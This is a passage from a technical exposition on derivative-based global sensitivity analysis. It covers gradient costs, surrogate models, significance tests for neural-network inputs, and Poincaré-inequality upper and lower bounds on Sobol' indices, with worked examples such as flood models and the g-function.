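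According to Kucherenko and Iooss, reverse mode gives the whole gradient with at most four to six times the computation of one model run, however many inputs there are. It needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values. A model with several outputs also needs a backward pass for each output, whereas finite differences cover all the outputs with the same runs.

The table gives the number of model runs needed for 1,000 points. Its last row is for total Sobol' indices, which the analyst can estimate by redrawing one input at a time.

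| Method | 8 inputs | 37 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu$ by finite differences | 9,000 | 38,000 | 1,001,000 |
| $\nu$ by reverse mode | 4,000–6,000 | 4,000–6,000 | 4,000–6,000 |
| Total Sobol' indices by redrawing | 9,000 | 38,000 | 1,001,000 |

If each run takes five minutes on one machine, a study with 1,000 inputs would take nine and a half years by finite differences and two to three weeks by reverse mode. With eight inputs, reverse mode is about twice as fast, which may not justify the work of adding it to an old simulator. Neural networks don't need this work because standard training software includes reverse mode.

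### Fewer points, or only a cheaper gradient?

The first and last rows of the table are identical because the redraw formula also needs one run at each point and one more per input. Averaging derivatives instead of variances therefore doesn't in itself reduce the number of runs. Reverse mode greatly reduces the computation needed for derivatives, but it can't do the same for the redraw formula, which compares outputs at points that are far apart.

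Kucherenko and Iooss report that $\nu$ generally also needs fewer points than the total indices to converge. This is true in the example model, where estimating the total variance due to $x_1$ takes about 3.6 times as many points as estimating $\nu_1$ to the same relative error. The redraw formula needs more points because its estimate also varies with how far the input randomly jumps. But for the input that is steep on a tenth of its range, $\nu$ needs almost nine times as many points as the redraw formula, because only one random point in ten lands on the steep part, while most redraws cross it or come close to it. The claim therefore seems safe for smooth models but not for abrupt ones.

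Kucherenko and Iooss tested convergence on the reduced Morris function, a polynomial in four inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1. Its largest coefficients belong to products of two or three inputs. They computed the slopes by finite differences with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ at 20 to 500 random points, then divided each $\nu_i$ by $\pi^2D$ to get an upper limit on the total Sobol' index. For comparison, they estimated the indices themselves from two samples of 100,000 points. With at least 30 points, which required 150 model runs, the estimated limits were above the indices for all four inputs, as they should be.

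Thirty points are not always enough. In the two-input example, the relative standard error of $\nu_1$ at 30 points is 20 per cent, while the true limit is only 22 per cent above the total index. The estimated limit would therefore fall below the index roughly one time in five.

### When there is no gradient

Many simulators have no reverse mode and are too slow for finite differences. The usual solution is to fit a surrogate, a cheap approximation to the model, from a few hundred runs and differentiate that instead. (The surrogate has to be smooth, which rules out decision trees.)

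Polynomial chaos is a common choice. It approximates the model by a weighted sum

$$f(x) \approx \sum_{\alpha} c_\alpha \Phi_\alpha(x),$$

in which each $\Phi_\alpha$ is a product of one-input polynomials, and the label $\alpha$ lists their degrees. The polynomials suit the input distribution in such a way that different terms are uncorrelated and every term except the constant has variance 1. Regression on the model runs gives the coefficients, and the variance due to an input is the sum of $c_\alpha^2$ over the terms that contain it.

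Sudret and Mai (2014) showed in *Computing derivative-based global sensitivity measures using polynomial chaos expansions* how to compute $\nu$ from the same coefficients. The derivative of each polynomial is a combination of polynomials of lower degree, so the surrogate's slope in $x_i$ is also a weighted sum of these polynomials, and $\nu_i$ is the sum of the squared weights. For the valley $(x_1-\tfrac12)^2$, the only term besides the constant is the second-degree polynomial, with $c^2 = 1/180$. Its derivative is $\sqrt{60}$ times the first-degree polynomial, so $\nu_1 = 60c^2 = 60/180 = 1/3$, the value found earlier by direct averaging.

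Sudret and Mai fitted a surrogate to 500 runs of the full Morris function, which has 20 inputs, and correctly identified the ten unimportant ones. Their reference calculation of total Sobol' indices by random sampling took 110,000 runs. On another standard test function, with 15 normally distributed inputs, they used 600 runs for the surrogate and 170,000 for the reference calculation. Most of this saving comes from the surrogate, not from $\nu$. The same 500 runs also gave the total indices, with narrower confidence intervals than the 110,000 runs did. Once a good polynomial surrogate exists, the total index takes as little computation as $\nu$, so an analyst who wants shares of variance has little reason to use $\nu$ instead.

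A Gaussian process is a surrogate that gives an uncertainty with each prediction. If it is smooth enough, it also gives a mean and a variance for the slope at each point, and the expected squared slope is the square of that mean plus the variance. Squaring the mean alone would make the score too low when the slope is uncertain.

The uncertainty can also help decide which run to do next. *Active Learning for Derivative-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis with Gaussian Processes* (2024) introduced rules that pick the point expected to give the most information about the slope, its absolute value or its square. Earlier rules mostly aimed to make the surrogate accurate overall, which does not guarantee accurate slopes. On synthetic and real problems, the new rules considerably sped up the analysis when few runs were available. *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity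 Analysis* criticizes them for treating the partial derivatives as independent. One run gives information about all the slopes near it, so ignoring the links between them can lead to a wrong estimate of how informative the run will be.

### Poincaré chaos

The derivatives of the polynomials in a polynomial chaos expansion are usually correlated with one another, which makes the formula for $\nu$ cumbersome. Poincaré chaos replaces them with functions whose derivatives are also uncorrelated. For an input uniform between 0 and 1, these functions are the cosines $\sqrt2\cos(j\pi x)$, for $j = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. For most other distributions a computer has to find them numerically. Lüthen, Roustant and colleagues (2023), in *Global sensitivity analysis using derivative-based sparse Poincaré chaos expansions*, proved that no other family of functions has this property, and derived a closed formula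 for the score:

$$\nu_i = \sum_{\alpha:\,\alpha_i \ge 1} \lambda_{i,\alpha_i}\, c_\alpha^2$$

The sum runs over the terms that contain $x_i$, and $\lambda_{i,j}$ is the mean squared slope of the $j$-th function for that input, which is $j^2\pi^2$ for the cosines. Without the $\lambda$'s, the sum is the variance due to $x_i$, so the two measures differ only in how heavily they weight the wavier terms.

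If the simulator does provide gradients, they can help to fit the surrogate. Lüthen and colleagues tried this on Mascaret, a river flood simulator, for a stretch of the French river Vienne with 37 uncertain inputs. They used a reverse-mode version of the code to compute the derivatives and fitted surrogates to between 30 and 300 points. With only 30 points, the surrogates fitted to derivatives gave non-zero Sobol' indices to two inputs of low importance, while half of the estimates from surrogates fitted to outputs were zero. With many points, however, the derivative-based surrogates had errors almost ten times as large when predicting water height. The surrogate with the lowest prediction error therefore does not necessarily give the best sensitivity scores.

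*Gradient-enhanced global sensitivity analysis with Poincaré chaos expansions* (Roustant, Lüthen and colleagues, 2026) combines outputs and slopes in one regression, so $N$ points supply $N(d+1)$ equations. It also allows a weight that multiplies the squared slope before averaging. With a suitable weight, the family of functions includes straight lines, which suits models with a strong linear trend. The score is then a weighted version of $\nu$, and its values are not comparable with the unweighted ones.

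Roustant and colleagues tested the method on a smooth function of four inputs and on a flood-cost model with eight. With the same number of points, surrogates that used gradients gave more accurate total Sobol' indices, and they were still more accurate when a gradient was assumed to take as much computation as one model run. In the flood model, the weighted version with combined data was the most accurate. The advantage disappeared when they counted a gradient as eight runs, the number needed for finite differences. Designs of 20 and 40 points with gradients did about as well as designs of 160 and 320 points without them. A reverse-mode gradient takes as much computation as four to six runs, which is between these two assumptions, so the actual gain is probably modest for a model with so few inputs.

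### How surrogate error gets into the score

Suppose the surrogate equals the true model plus an error $e(x)$. Its score is then

$$\hat\nu_i = \nu_i + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right].$$

Only the slope of the surrogate's error affects the scores, not the error's size. Evaluating the surrogate at a million points removes the sampling error but doesn't change either extra term, so a tiny standard error from step 5 can be very misleading.

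A surrogate that is too smooth underestimates the score. In the valley example, a cosine expansion that stops at $j = 5$ captures 98 per cent of the variance due to $x_1$ but only 76 per cent of $\nu_1$, because the missing terms have large $\lambda$'s. Lüthen and colleagues met this problem in a flood-cost model, where the slope with respect to dyke height jumps at 8 metres. For some inputs, the surrogate's upper limit on the Sobol' index was below the true index.

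Spurious wiggles in a surrogate make the score too high. For an irrelevant input, the score can be too high but never too low, because the true slope is zero, so the first two terms vanish and the last one cannot be negative. Any fitted model that still uses the input will therefore produce a positive score for it.

### Testing whether a score differs from zero

If the aim is to explain one particular network, a small positive score is a fact about that network and needs no test. A test is needed when the network is used to estimate an unknown real-world relationship and the question is whether the input plays any part in it.

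Horel and Giesecke (2019) developed such a test in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*. They assume that the outcome is $f_0(X)$ plus noise and fit a network $\hat f$ to $n$ observations. The null hypothesis is that $\nu_j = 0$ for the true function $f_0$, and the test statistic is the average squared slope of $\hat f$. The analyst rejects the hypothesis if the statistic is larger than fitting error alone would plausibly produce.

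The difficulty is to know how large that is. The usual approximation treats a statistic as a linear function of the fitting error, but a square is flat at zero, so the linear part vanishes under the null hypothesis. Horel and Giesecke therefore used a second-order approximation. They showed that the fitting error, multiplied by a factor $r_n$ that grows with the sample, behaves like a random function $h^*$, and that

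$$r_n^2\,\hat\nu_j \;\to\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial h^*}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right], \qquad r_n = \left(\frac{n}{\log n}\right)^{\frac{d+1}{2(2d+1)}}.$$

With eight inputs, the score of an irrelevant input shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. The limiting distribution has no simple table of critical values, so the analyst simulates it in one of two ways. The series method represents $h^*$ as a sum of waves with random coefficients. It needs a bound on the size of $f_0$ and its derivatives, which Horel and Giesecke estimated by adding pure-noise inputs to the data. The discretisation method generates 500 networks with random weights and draws a random number for each. It then picks the network with the largest number and records its average squared slope. Ten thousand repetitions give the distribution. Neither method requires refitting the original network.

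Horel and Giesecke tried the test on simulated data with eight independent inputs, uniform between −1 and 1:

$$Y = 8 + X_1^2 + X_2X_3 + \cos X_4 + e^{X_5X_6} + 0.1X_7 + \text{noise}$$

A network with 25 hidden units, trained on 100,000 observations, gave $X_1$ a score of 1.31, close to the true 1.33. It gave $X_7$ a score of 0.0101 and $X_8$, which has no effect, a score of 0.0000042. In 250 simulated datasets, the test at the 5 per cent level always detected all seven relevant inputs, while a t-test in a linear regression reliably detected only $X_7$. The series method gave a false positive for $X_8$ in 35 per cent of the datasets, and the discretisation method gave none.

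A well-calibrated test at the 5 per cent level should be wrong about 5 per cent of the time, so the series method is far too lenient and the discretisation method looks too strict. Horel and Giesecke are therefore too generous in calling the discretisation result perfect. The strictness did no harm here because the task was easy, with very little noise and a score for even the weakest real input that was 2,400 times that of $X_8$. The experiment does not show how often the test would miss a faint effect in noisy data.

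The proof also covers only networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which turn any input into a value between 0 and 1 along a smooth S-shaped curve. Deeper networks violate one of its conditions. *A Sieve Quasi-likelihood Ratio Test for Neural Networks* (2022) covers the same kind of network, but its test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, so the critical value can be read from standard tables. *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2023) uses permutations of the data instead of deriving a distribution. It offers one test for any association, based on whether the slope is zero everywhere, and another for a non-linear association, based on whether the slope is constant.

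Horel and Giesecke also applied their test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, with 68 inputs. All but four inputs were significant at the 5 per cent level. The previous sale price had the highest score, 1.64, while the floor area of the house, in tenth place, scored only 0.057. With tens of thousands of observations, even a very weak effect can be significant, so an analyst who wants a short list of inputs still has to decide how large a score must be to matter.

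## What does a score say about an input's share of the output variance?

The floor area of the Merced County houses had a score of 0.057, but it is hard to tell from that number alone how much floor area matters. A share of the output variance is easier to judge. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2018), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, suggest for example that an analyst could ignore an input whose total Sobol' index is below about 5 per cent. For independent inputs, a theorem turns the score into an upper limit on that index:

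$$S_i^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{C_P\,\nu_i}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the output variance and $C_P$ is the Poincaré constant, which depends on the distribution of $x_i$ but not on the model. Sobol' and Kucherenko proved the theorem for uniform and normal inputs in 2009. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2013) extended it to a wide class of continuous distributions in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures: general links with Sobol' indices and numerical tests*.

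### Why the bound holds

The proof takes one input at a time. Let $z$ stand for all the inputs other than $x_i$.

1. Average $f$ over $x_i$ while $z$ stays fixed, and call the result $v(z)$. The remainder $u_i = f - v(z)$ is the sum of all the pieces of $f$ that contain $x_i$, so its variance is $D_i^{\text{tot}}$, the total variance due to $x_i$. For every $z$, it averages to zero over $x_i$.
2. Since $v$ does not contain $x_i$, the remainder has the same slope as the model: $\partial u_i/\partial x_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$.
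3. Hold $z$ fixed, so that $u_i$ is a function of one variable with mean zero. The Poincaré inequality states that every such function $g$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[g^2] \le C_P\,\mathbb{E}[g'^2]$. In words, a function with small slopes cannot stray far from its average.
4. Average both sides over $z$. The left side becomes $D_i^{\text{tot}}$ and the right side becomes $C_P\,\nu_i$. Dividing by $D$ gives the theorem.

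The last two steps use the independence of the inputs, which gives $x_i$ the same distribution for every $z$, so one constant works for all $z$. Correlated inputs need a different treatment. The theorem covers functions with kinks, such as networks with ReLU units, but not functions with jumps.

For an input uniform between 0 and 1, the cosines of Poincaré chaos give a short proof of the inequality itself. Write $g$ as a sum of terms $c_j\sqrt2\cos(j\pi x)$. Then

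$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \sum_j c_j^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g'^2] = \sum_j j^2\pi^2 c_j^2 \ge \pi^2 \sum_j c_j^2,$$

and so $C_P = 1/\pi^2$. The two sides are equal only if $g$ consists of the first cosine, which makes half a wave across the interval. Wavier terms add far more to $\nu$ than to the variance, and this makes the bound loose. The ripple $0.1\sin(40\pi x_3)$ from the first section is an extreme case. It contributes 0.7 per cent of the output variance, while its upper bound is 11.9, or 1,190 per cent.

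### Constants for common distributions

| Distribution of $x_i$ | Poincaré constant | Variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on $[a,b]$ | $(b-a)^2/\pi^2$ | $(b-a)^2/12$ | 1.22 |
| Normal | $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma^2$ | 1 |
| Exponential with rate $\lambda$ | $4/\lambda^2$ | $1/\lambda^2$ | 4 |
| Symmetric triangular on $[-1,1]$ | 0.173 | 0.167 | 1.04 |

The ratio in the last column is the factor by which the bound overestimates the index of an input with a linear effect. If $f = a(z)\,x_i + b(z)$, the remainder $u_i$ is $a(z)$ times the distance of $x_i$ from its mean. Its variance is therefore $\sigma_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[a^2] = \sigma_i^2\nu_i$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $x_i$. On the interval from 0 to 1, the index is exactly $\nu_i/(12D)$, as in the first section, and the bound, $\nu_i/(\pi^2D)$, is about 22 per cent higher. In the model $u_1 + 2u_2 + 6u_1u_2$, which is linear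 in each input, the bounds are 0.61 and 1.06 and the true indices are 0.5 and 0.875. For the valley $(x_1-\tfrac12)^2$, which is far from linear, the bound is six times the true index.

The Poincaré constant is never smaller than the variance of the input, because the inequality must hold for linear functions. For a normal input the two are equal, so the bound is exact for linear effects. For an exponential input with rate $\lambda$, the constant is much larger than the variance. No function reaches equality in that case, but *On one dimensional weighted Poincaré inequalities for global sensitivity analysis* (Heredia, Joulin and Roustant, 2024) shows that functions of the form $e^{\eta x}$ come arbitrarily close as $\eta$ approaches $\lambda/2$ from below. The constant must be large enough to cover these rapidly growing functions, even if the model contains nothing like them.

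Truncating an input's distribution can tighten the bound, sometimes a great deal. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss proved that restricting a distribution to a shorter interval never increases its constant. For an exponential input with rate 1, cutting off everything above 5 removes only 0.7 per cent of the probability but reduces the constant from 4 to 1.55. Analysts can often truncate because they know a physical limit that the input cannot exceed.

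### From a general formula to exact constants

Lamboni and colleagues gave a formula for continuous distributions in general. With $F$ for the cumulative distribution function, which is the probability of a value below $x$, and $\rho$ for the density, it is

$$C_P \le 4\left[\sup_x \frac{\min\big(F(x),\,1-F(x)\big)}{\rho(x)}\right]^2.$$

The fraction is large where the density is low although much of the probability still lies on both sides. A function can change steeply at such a place and separate two large groups of values, while few points land on the steep part and raise $\nu$. (A distribution with a gap in the middle has no finite constant at all.)

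The formula gives the exact constant $4/\lambda^2$ for the exponential distribution, but for a normal input it gives $2\pi\sigma^2$, more than six times the exact value. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss improved it by replacing $\min(F, 1-F)$ with $F(1-F)$, which reduces the constant for a normal input to about $1.57\sigma^2$.

They also showed how to compute the exact constant. The task is to find the function $g$ with mean zero that has the smallest possible ratio of $\mathbb{E}[g'^2]$ to $\mathbb{E}[g^2]$, because $C_P$ is one divided by that ratio. On a bounded interval where the density stays positive, the best $g$ solves a differential equation with zero slope at both ends:

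$$g'' + (\log\rho)'\,g' = -\kappa g, \qquad C_P = 1/\kappa_1,$$

where $\kappa_1$ is the smallest positive $\kappa$ for which a solution exists. A computer cuts the interval into short pieces, approximates $g$ by a straight line on each, and solves the resulting matrix problem. The R package *sensitivity* includes this calculation. It takes no model runs, since only the input's distribution enters.

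A simplified flood model that both groups used shows how much this matters. The model has eight inputs, and its output is the height of a river above its dyke in a year's worst flood. The bounds in this table are the mean squared derivatives that Lamboni and colleagues reported, multiplied by the constants of Roustant, Barthe and Iooss.

| Input | Total index | Bound, general formula | Bound, exact constant |
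|---|---|---|---|
| River flow | 0.353 | 2.81 | 0.51 |
| Dyke height | 0.276 | (exact constant already known) | 0.34 |
| Downstream riverbed level | 0.186 | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Riverbed friction | 0.139 | 1.24 | 0.19 |
| Bank level | 0.036 | 0.21 | 0.036 |

With the general formula, even the bank level looks as if it might matter. With the exact constants its bound falls below 5 per cent, and the order of the inputs matches the order of their total indices. (Lamboni and colleagues originally printed 0.198 for friction, but the later paper points out that they had omitted a factor of $2\pi$.)

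Multiplying by the constant also cancels the input's units, since the constant has the units of the input squared. River flow is the most important input but ranks seventh out of eight by raw $\nu$, because its unit is the cubic metre per second and a change of one unit is tiny.

Roustant, Barthe and Iooss repeated the comparison on the Mascaret model of the river Vienne, using 20,000 gradients. Earlier work had found bounds close to zero for 32 of the 37 inputs. For the river's discharge, one of the other five, the total index was 0.239, and the bound was 1.50 with the general formula and 0.235 with the exact constant. The second bound is slightly below the index because both are estimates with sampling errors. For one of the uniformly distributed friction coefficients, the bound was 0.625 and the index 0.456.

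Roustant, Barthe and Iooss conclude from the simplified model that the bounds now give reliable information about how influential each input is. This is true of both flood models, but it depends on the outputs responding fairly steadily to each input. The exact constant cannot correct for a model whose output bends or oscillates.

Transforming every input to a uniform one lets us always use $1/\pi^2$, but it can make the upper bound useless. The transformation changes $\nu$ but not the total Sobol' indices. For $f = x_1 + x_2$ with two standard normal inputs, each input has $\nu = 1$, and the upper bound of 1/2 equals the total index. After the transformation, the ends of the unit interval map to infinity, so the model's slopes there grow without limit, and both the mean squared derivative and the bound become infinite.

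### Weighting the slopes

The bound for uniform inputs treats a steep stretch in the same way wherever it lies. For the variance, the position matters. Two independent draws of $x_i$ fall on opposite sides of a point $x$ with probability $2x(1-x)$, so a rise in the middle of the range separates many pairs of draws, while the same rise near one end separates few. Kucherenko and Song therefore introduced a weighted score,

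$$\varsigma_i = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[x_i(1-x_i)\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right], \qquad S_i^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{\varsigma_i}{D}.$$

The proof can follow the cosine argument with Legendre polynomials in place of the cosines. For the polynomial of degree $n$, the average of $x(1-x)g'^2$ is $n(n+1)$ times the average of $g^2$. The smallest nonzero factor is 2, for the straight line, which explains the 1/2 in the score. The weighted bound is therefore exact for linear effects. Kucherenko and Song state that only constant functions give equality in the underlying inequality, but their linear example contradicts this.

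In the valley model, the weighted bound is three times the true contribution of $x_1$, while the unweighted bound is six times. But for input $b$ from earlier, which has slope 5 on the middle tenth of its range, weighting raises the bound from 0.25 to 0.31, because the whole rise lies where the weight is largest. The variance $b$ actually contributes is 0.058. Both bounds are valid and use the same slopes, so an analyst can compute both and keep the smaller.

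The same idea works for other distributions. Heredia and colleagues start from any steadily increasing or decreasing function $g$ with mean zero and finite variance, and construct the weight that makes the inequality exact for it:

$$w(x) = \frac{\int_x^{b} g(t)\,\rho(t)\,dt}{g'(x)\,\rho(x)},$$

where $b$ is the upper end of the range. The bound is then $\mathbb{E}[w(x_i)(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2]/D$, with no further constant. If $g$ is a straight line and the input is uniform on $[0,1]$, the integral is $(x-x^2)/2$ and the weight is $x(1-x)/2$, as above. Straight lines give these weights for other inputs:

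| Distribution of $x_i$ | Weight |
|---|---|
| Uniform on $[a,b]$ | $(x-a)(b-x)/2$ |
| Normal | $\sigma^2$ |
| Exponential with rate $\lambda$ | $x/\lambda$ |
| Beta with parameters $\alpha,\beta$ | $x(1-x)/(\alpha+\beta)$ |
| Pareto with minimum $m$ and exponent $\alpha > 2$ | $x(x-m)/(\alpha-1)$ |

Kucherenko's slides list several of these weights and credit them to Song and colleagues (2019). The slides divide the uniform weight by $b-a$, which is correct only for an interval of length one. For an exponential input with a linear effect, the weight removes the fourfold overestimate. For a normal input, the weight is constant, so it doesn't change the bound, which is already exact for linear effects.

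### Heavy-tailed inputs

Some distributions have no Poincaré constant, including the Pareto distribution, a common model for incomes and insurance claims. A function that is zero up to a high threshold $t$ and then rises with slope 1 shows why. Its mean squared slope is the probability that $x$ exceeds $t$, and its variance is roughly that probability multiplied by the mean squared excess over $t$. For an exponential input, the excess has the same distribution however high the threshold is, so the ratio of variance to mean squared slope stays bounded. For a Pareto input, the typical excess grows in proportion to $t$, so no constant can bound the ratio for every threshold.

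A weight that grows with $x$ solves the problem by counting slopes in the tail more heavily. The Pareto weight in the table works whenever the input has a finite variance. For heavier tails, Heredia and colleagues proved an inequality with weight $x^2$ and constant $4/\alpha^2$, which holds for every positive exponent $\alpha$. This inequality is the ordinary exponential bound for a model that takes $\log x$ as its input, because the logarithm of a Pareto variable with minimum 1 has an exponential distribution with rate $\alpha$, and the slope with respect to $\log x$ is $x$ times the slope with respect to $x$.

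The model's output variance and the weighted average of its squared slopes must still both be finite. A linear effect of a Pareto input with exponent below 2 fails both conditions, but a logarithmic effect of the same input satisfies them.

### Fitting the weight to the model

The weighted bound is exact if $x_i$ enters the model as $g(x_i)$ multiplied by some function of the other inputs, plus terms without $x_i$. It is close to exact if the true shape is close to $g$. Heredia and colleagues therefore propose estimating the main effect of $x_i$ from the data and using the estimate as $g$. They prove that the resulting weight converges to the ideal one as the sample grows.

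The estimated main effect must be strictly increasing or decreasing, and its slope must converge everywhere on the interval, which few standard smoothing methods guarantee. Any function that meets the conditions on $g$ gives a valid bound, however, so a poor estimate makes the bound looser but not false. On the flood model, the weighted bounds were clearly closer to the total indices than the unweighted ones. Weighting doesn't improve the bound for an input with a valley-shaped main effect, because that effect is not monotonic.

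### Lower bounds

An upper bound cannot show that an input is important, so it would be useful to have a lower bound as well. For normal inputs, one follows from the signed mean of the slopes, $m_i = \mathbb{E}[\partial f/\partial x_i]$. Integration by parts gives

$$\sigma_i^2\, m_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(x_i-\mu_i)\,u_i\big],$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean of $x_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the right side is at most $\sigma_i^2$ times $D_i^{\text{tot}}$. Together with the upper bound, this means that

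$$\frac{\sigma_i^2\, m_i^2}{D} \;\le\; S_i^{\text{tot}} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\nu_i}{D}.$$

The lower bound with $\sigma_i^2$ holds whatever the input's mean. Kucherenko and Iooss print a weaker bound, with $\sigma_i^4/(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2)$ in place of $\sigma_i^2$, and object that Kucherenko and Song had proved the stronger one only for inputs with mean zero. Kucherenko and Iooss get the weaker bound only because they multiply $u_i$ by $x_i$ instead of $x_i-\mu_i$ in their proof. Since $u_i$ averages to zero, subtracting the mean leaves the right side of the first formula unchanged and makes the second factor in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality as small as possible. For an input with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the weaker bound is 101 times smaller.

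The gap between the two bounds is $\sigma_i^2$ times the variance of the slopes, divided by $D$. An analyst who has the mean and standard deviation of the slopes, which NeuralSens reports, can calculate both bounds. In the test function $X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$ with standard normal inputs, the slope in $X_2$ is constant, so the two bounds meet at the true index of 0.11. The slope in $X_1$ averages to zero, so the bounds are 0 and 1.78. The true index is 0.89, but these bounds allow any value from 0 to 1.

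For uniform inputs, Kucherenko and Song derived two lower bounds on the total index. One compares the outputs at the two ends of the input's range and is zero for every linear effect. The other multiplies $u_i$ by a power $x_i^m$ and uses the $m$ that gives the largest bound. They report that this second bound reaches 48 per cent of the total index for a model linear in $x_i$, at $m \approx 3.7$. This is true only if the slope in $x_i$ does not depend on the other inputs. In the model $u_1 + 2u_2 + 6u_1u_2$, the slope in $x_1$ varies with $x_2$, and the bound is 0.06 while the total index is 0.5.

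Centring improves this bound too. Multiplying $u_i$ by $x_i - \tfrac12$ instead of a power, and integrating by parts as before, gives

$$S_i^{\text{tot}} \ge \frac{3}{D}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[x_i(1-x_i)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right]\right)^2.$$

In the same model this is 0.125 for $x_1$, twice the earlier value, and it is exact when the slope is constant. It also uses only the slopes the analyst already has, whereas Kucherenko and Song's bounds need extra model runs at the ends of each input's range. With finite differences, their pair of lower bounds takes $N(3d+1)$ runs instead of $N(d+1)$.

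The value 0.125 is also the first-order index of $x_1$. When the analyst multiplies $u_i$ by a function of $x_i$ alone and averages, all the interaction terms vanish, so lower bounds of this kind can never exceed the first-order index, and they miss an input that acts mainly through interactions. Poincaré chaos avoids this limitation by expressing the variance due to an input as a sum of squares. Stopping the sum early gives a lower bound, and the terms kept may include interactions. Heredia and colleagues found that weights also improved these lower bounds on the flood model. However, the guarantee of a lower bound depends on accurate coefficients and is lost if they come from a poorly fitted surrogate.

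### Groups and pairs of inputs

Screening usually removes many inputs at once, and twenty inputs that each account for 1 per cent of the variance may matter together. A group's share of the variance is at most the sum of its members' total indices, so adding the upper bounds on those indices gives an upper bound on the group's share.

Sobol' and Kucherenko designed a separate score for groups of inputs, which Kucherenko and Iooss describe. It weights the squared slope in each input by $(1-3x+3x^2)/6$, half the mean squared distance from $x$ to a newly drawn value. If the inputs in a group have linear effects, their weighted scores sum to the total variance due to the group. For other models, the sum must be multiplied by $24/\pi^2$ to guarantee an upper bound on that variance. The weight is at least 1/24, so this bound is never tighter than the sum of the $\nu_i/(\pi^2D)$. The score is more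 useful for estimating the group's total variance when the model is nearly linear.

For a pair of inputs, applying the Poincaré inequality first in $x_i$ and then in $x_j$ limits their interaction:

$$S_{ij} \le \frac{C_P(x_i)\,C_P(x_j)}{D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right)^2\right],$$

where $S_{ij}$ is the share of the variance due to the piece $f_{ij}$. In the model above, the mixed derivative is 6 everywhere and the limit is 0.55, compared with a true interaction share of 0.375. A mixed derivative close to zero shows that two inputs hardly interact, which the ordinary $\nu$ values cannot show.

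### The g-function

A standard test of these bounds is the g-function, a product of V-shaped factors:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} \frac{|4x_i - 2| + a_i}{1 + a_i}$$

The inputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 1, and the number $a_i$ controls how much it varies. With $a_i = 0$ the factor ranges from 0 to 2, and with $a_i = 99$ it stays within 1 per cent of 1. Kucherenko and Song used eight inputs with $a = (0, 1, 4.5, 9, 99, 99, 99, 99)$.

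| Input | $a_i$ | Lower bound | Total index | Weighted upper bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0 | 0.166 | 0.788 | 3.149 | 3.828 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0.0416 | 0.242 | 0.969 | 1.178 |
| $x_3$ | 4.5 | 0.00549 | 0.0343 | 0.137 | 0.167 |
| $x_4$ | 9 | 0.00166 | 0.0105 | 0.0418 | 0.0509 |
| $x_5$ to $x_8$ | 99 | 0.000017 | 0.000105 | 0.00042 | 0.00051 |

The exact values follow from each factor's variance, $\tfrac13/(1+a_i)^2$, and its mean squared slope, $16/(1+a_i)^2$. The other seven factors multiply both numbers by the same amount, so $\nu_i$ is 48 times the total variance due to $x_i$ for every input. The upper bound divides $\nu_i$ by $\pi^2$, which makes it 4.9 times the total index. The weighted bound is four times the index.

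The bounds show that the last four inputs together account for at most 0.2 per cent of the variance. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, the upper bounds are above 1. No index can exceed 1, so these bounds give no information about the size of either index, although one is 0.242 and the other is 0.788.

Kucherenko and Song conclude that the lower and upper bounds allow an analyst to rank all the inputs correctly. The bounds do give the right order, but only because every input enters through the same V shape, which makes the overestimate the same for all of them. The bounds don't prove that $x_1$ matters more than $x_3$, because the lower bound of $x_1$, 0.166, is just below the upper bound of $x_3$, 0.167. The weighted upper bound of $x_3$, 0.137, is low enough to prove it. But even with the weighted bound, we can't prove that $x_2$ matters more than $x_4$, because the lower bound of $x_2$ is 0.0416 and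 the weighted upper bound of $x_4$ is 0.0418, although the true indices differ by a factor of 23.

### Why screening is safer than ranking

The ratio of the upper bound to the total index is never below 1, but its size depends on the shape of the model. It is 1 for a linear effect of a normal input, 1.22 for a linear effect of a uniform one, 4.9 for the V, 6 for the valley and 1,600 for the ripple. Screening only requires the ratio to be at least 1, since a bound of 0.01 then guarantees an index of at most 0.01. Ranking requires the ratio to be similar for all the inputs, and checking this takes a good deal of prior knowledge about the model. An input is therefore unimportant if its $\nu$ is small after scaling by $C_P$ and $D$, but an input with a large $\nu$ may or may not be important.

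Lamboni and colleagues tested the bounds on the 20-input Morris function, after giving some inputs normal, exponential, Gumbel or Weibull distributions. The ten unimportant inputs all had bounds of 0.014 or less. These bounds sum to 0.043, so fixing all ten inputs at randomly drawn values would cause an average squared error of at most about 9 per cent of the output variance. Some important inputs had bounds far above their total indices. The exponential input $X_3$ had a total index of 0.165 and a bound of 7.98, and the Weibull input $X_5$ had a total index of 0.055 and a bound of 1.53. $X_5$ had the second-largest bound of the 20 inputs, although eight inputs had larger total indices.

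Lamboni and colleagues suspect that the exponential and Weibull distributions are mainly responsible for the loose bounds, because they occasionally produce large values at which the derivatives are extreme. This can only be part of the explanation, because $X_7$ is uniform and its bound of 0.675 is still about ten times its index of 0.069. $X_7$ enters the function through the same curved transformation as $X_3$ and $X_5$, so the curvature makes the bound loose even when the input is uniform.

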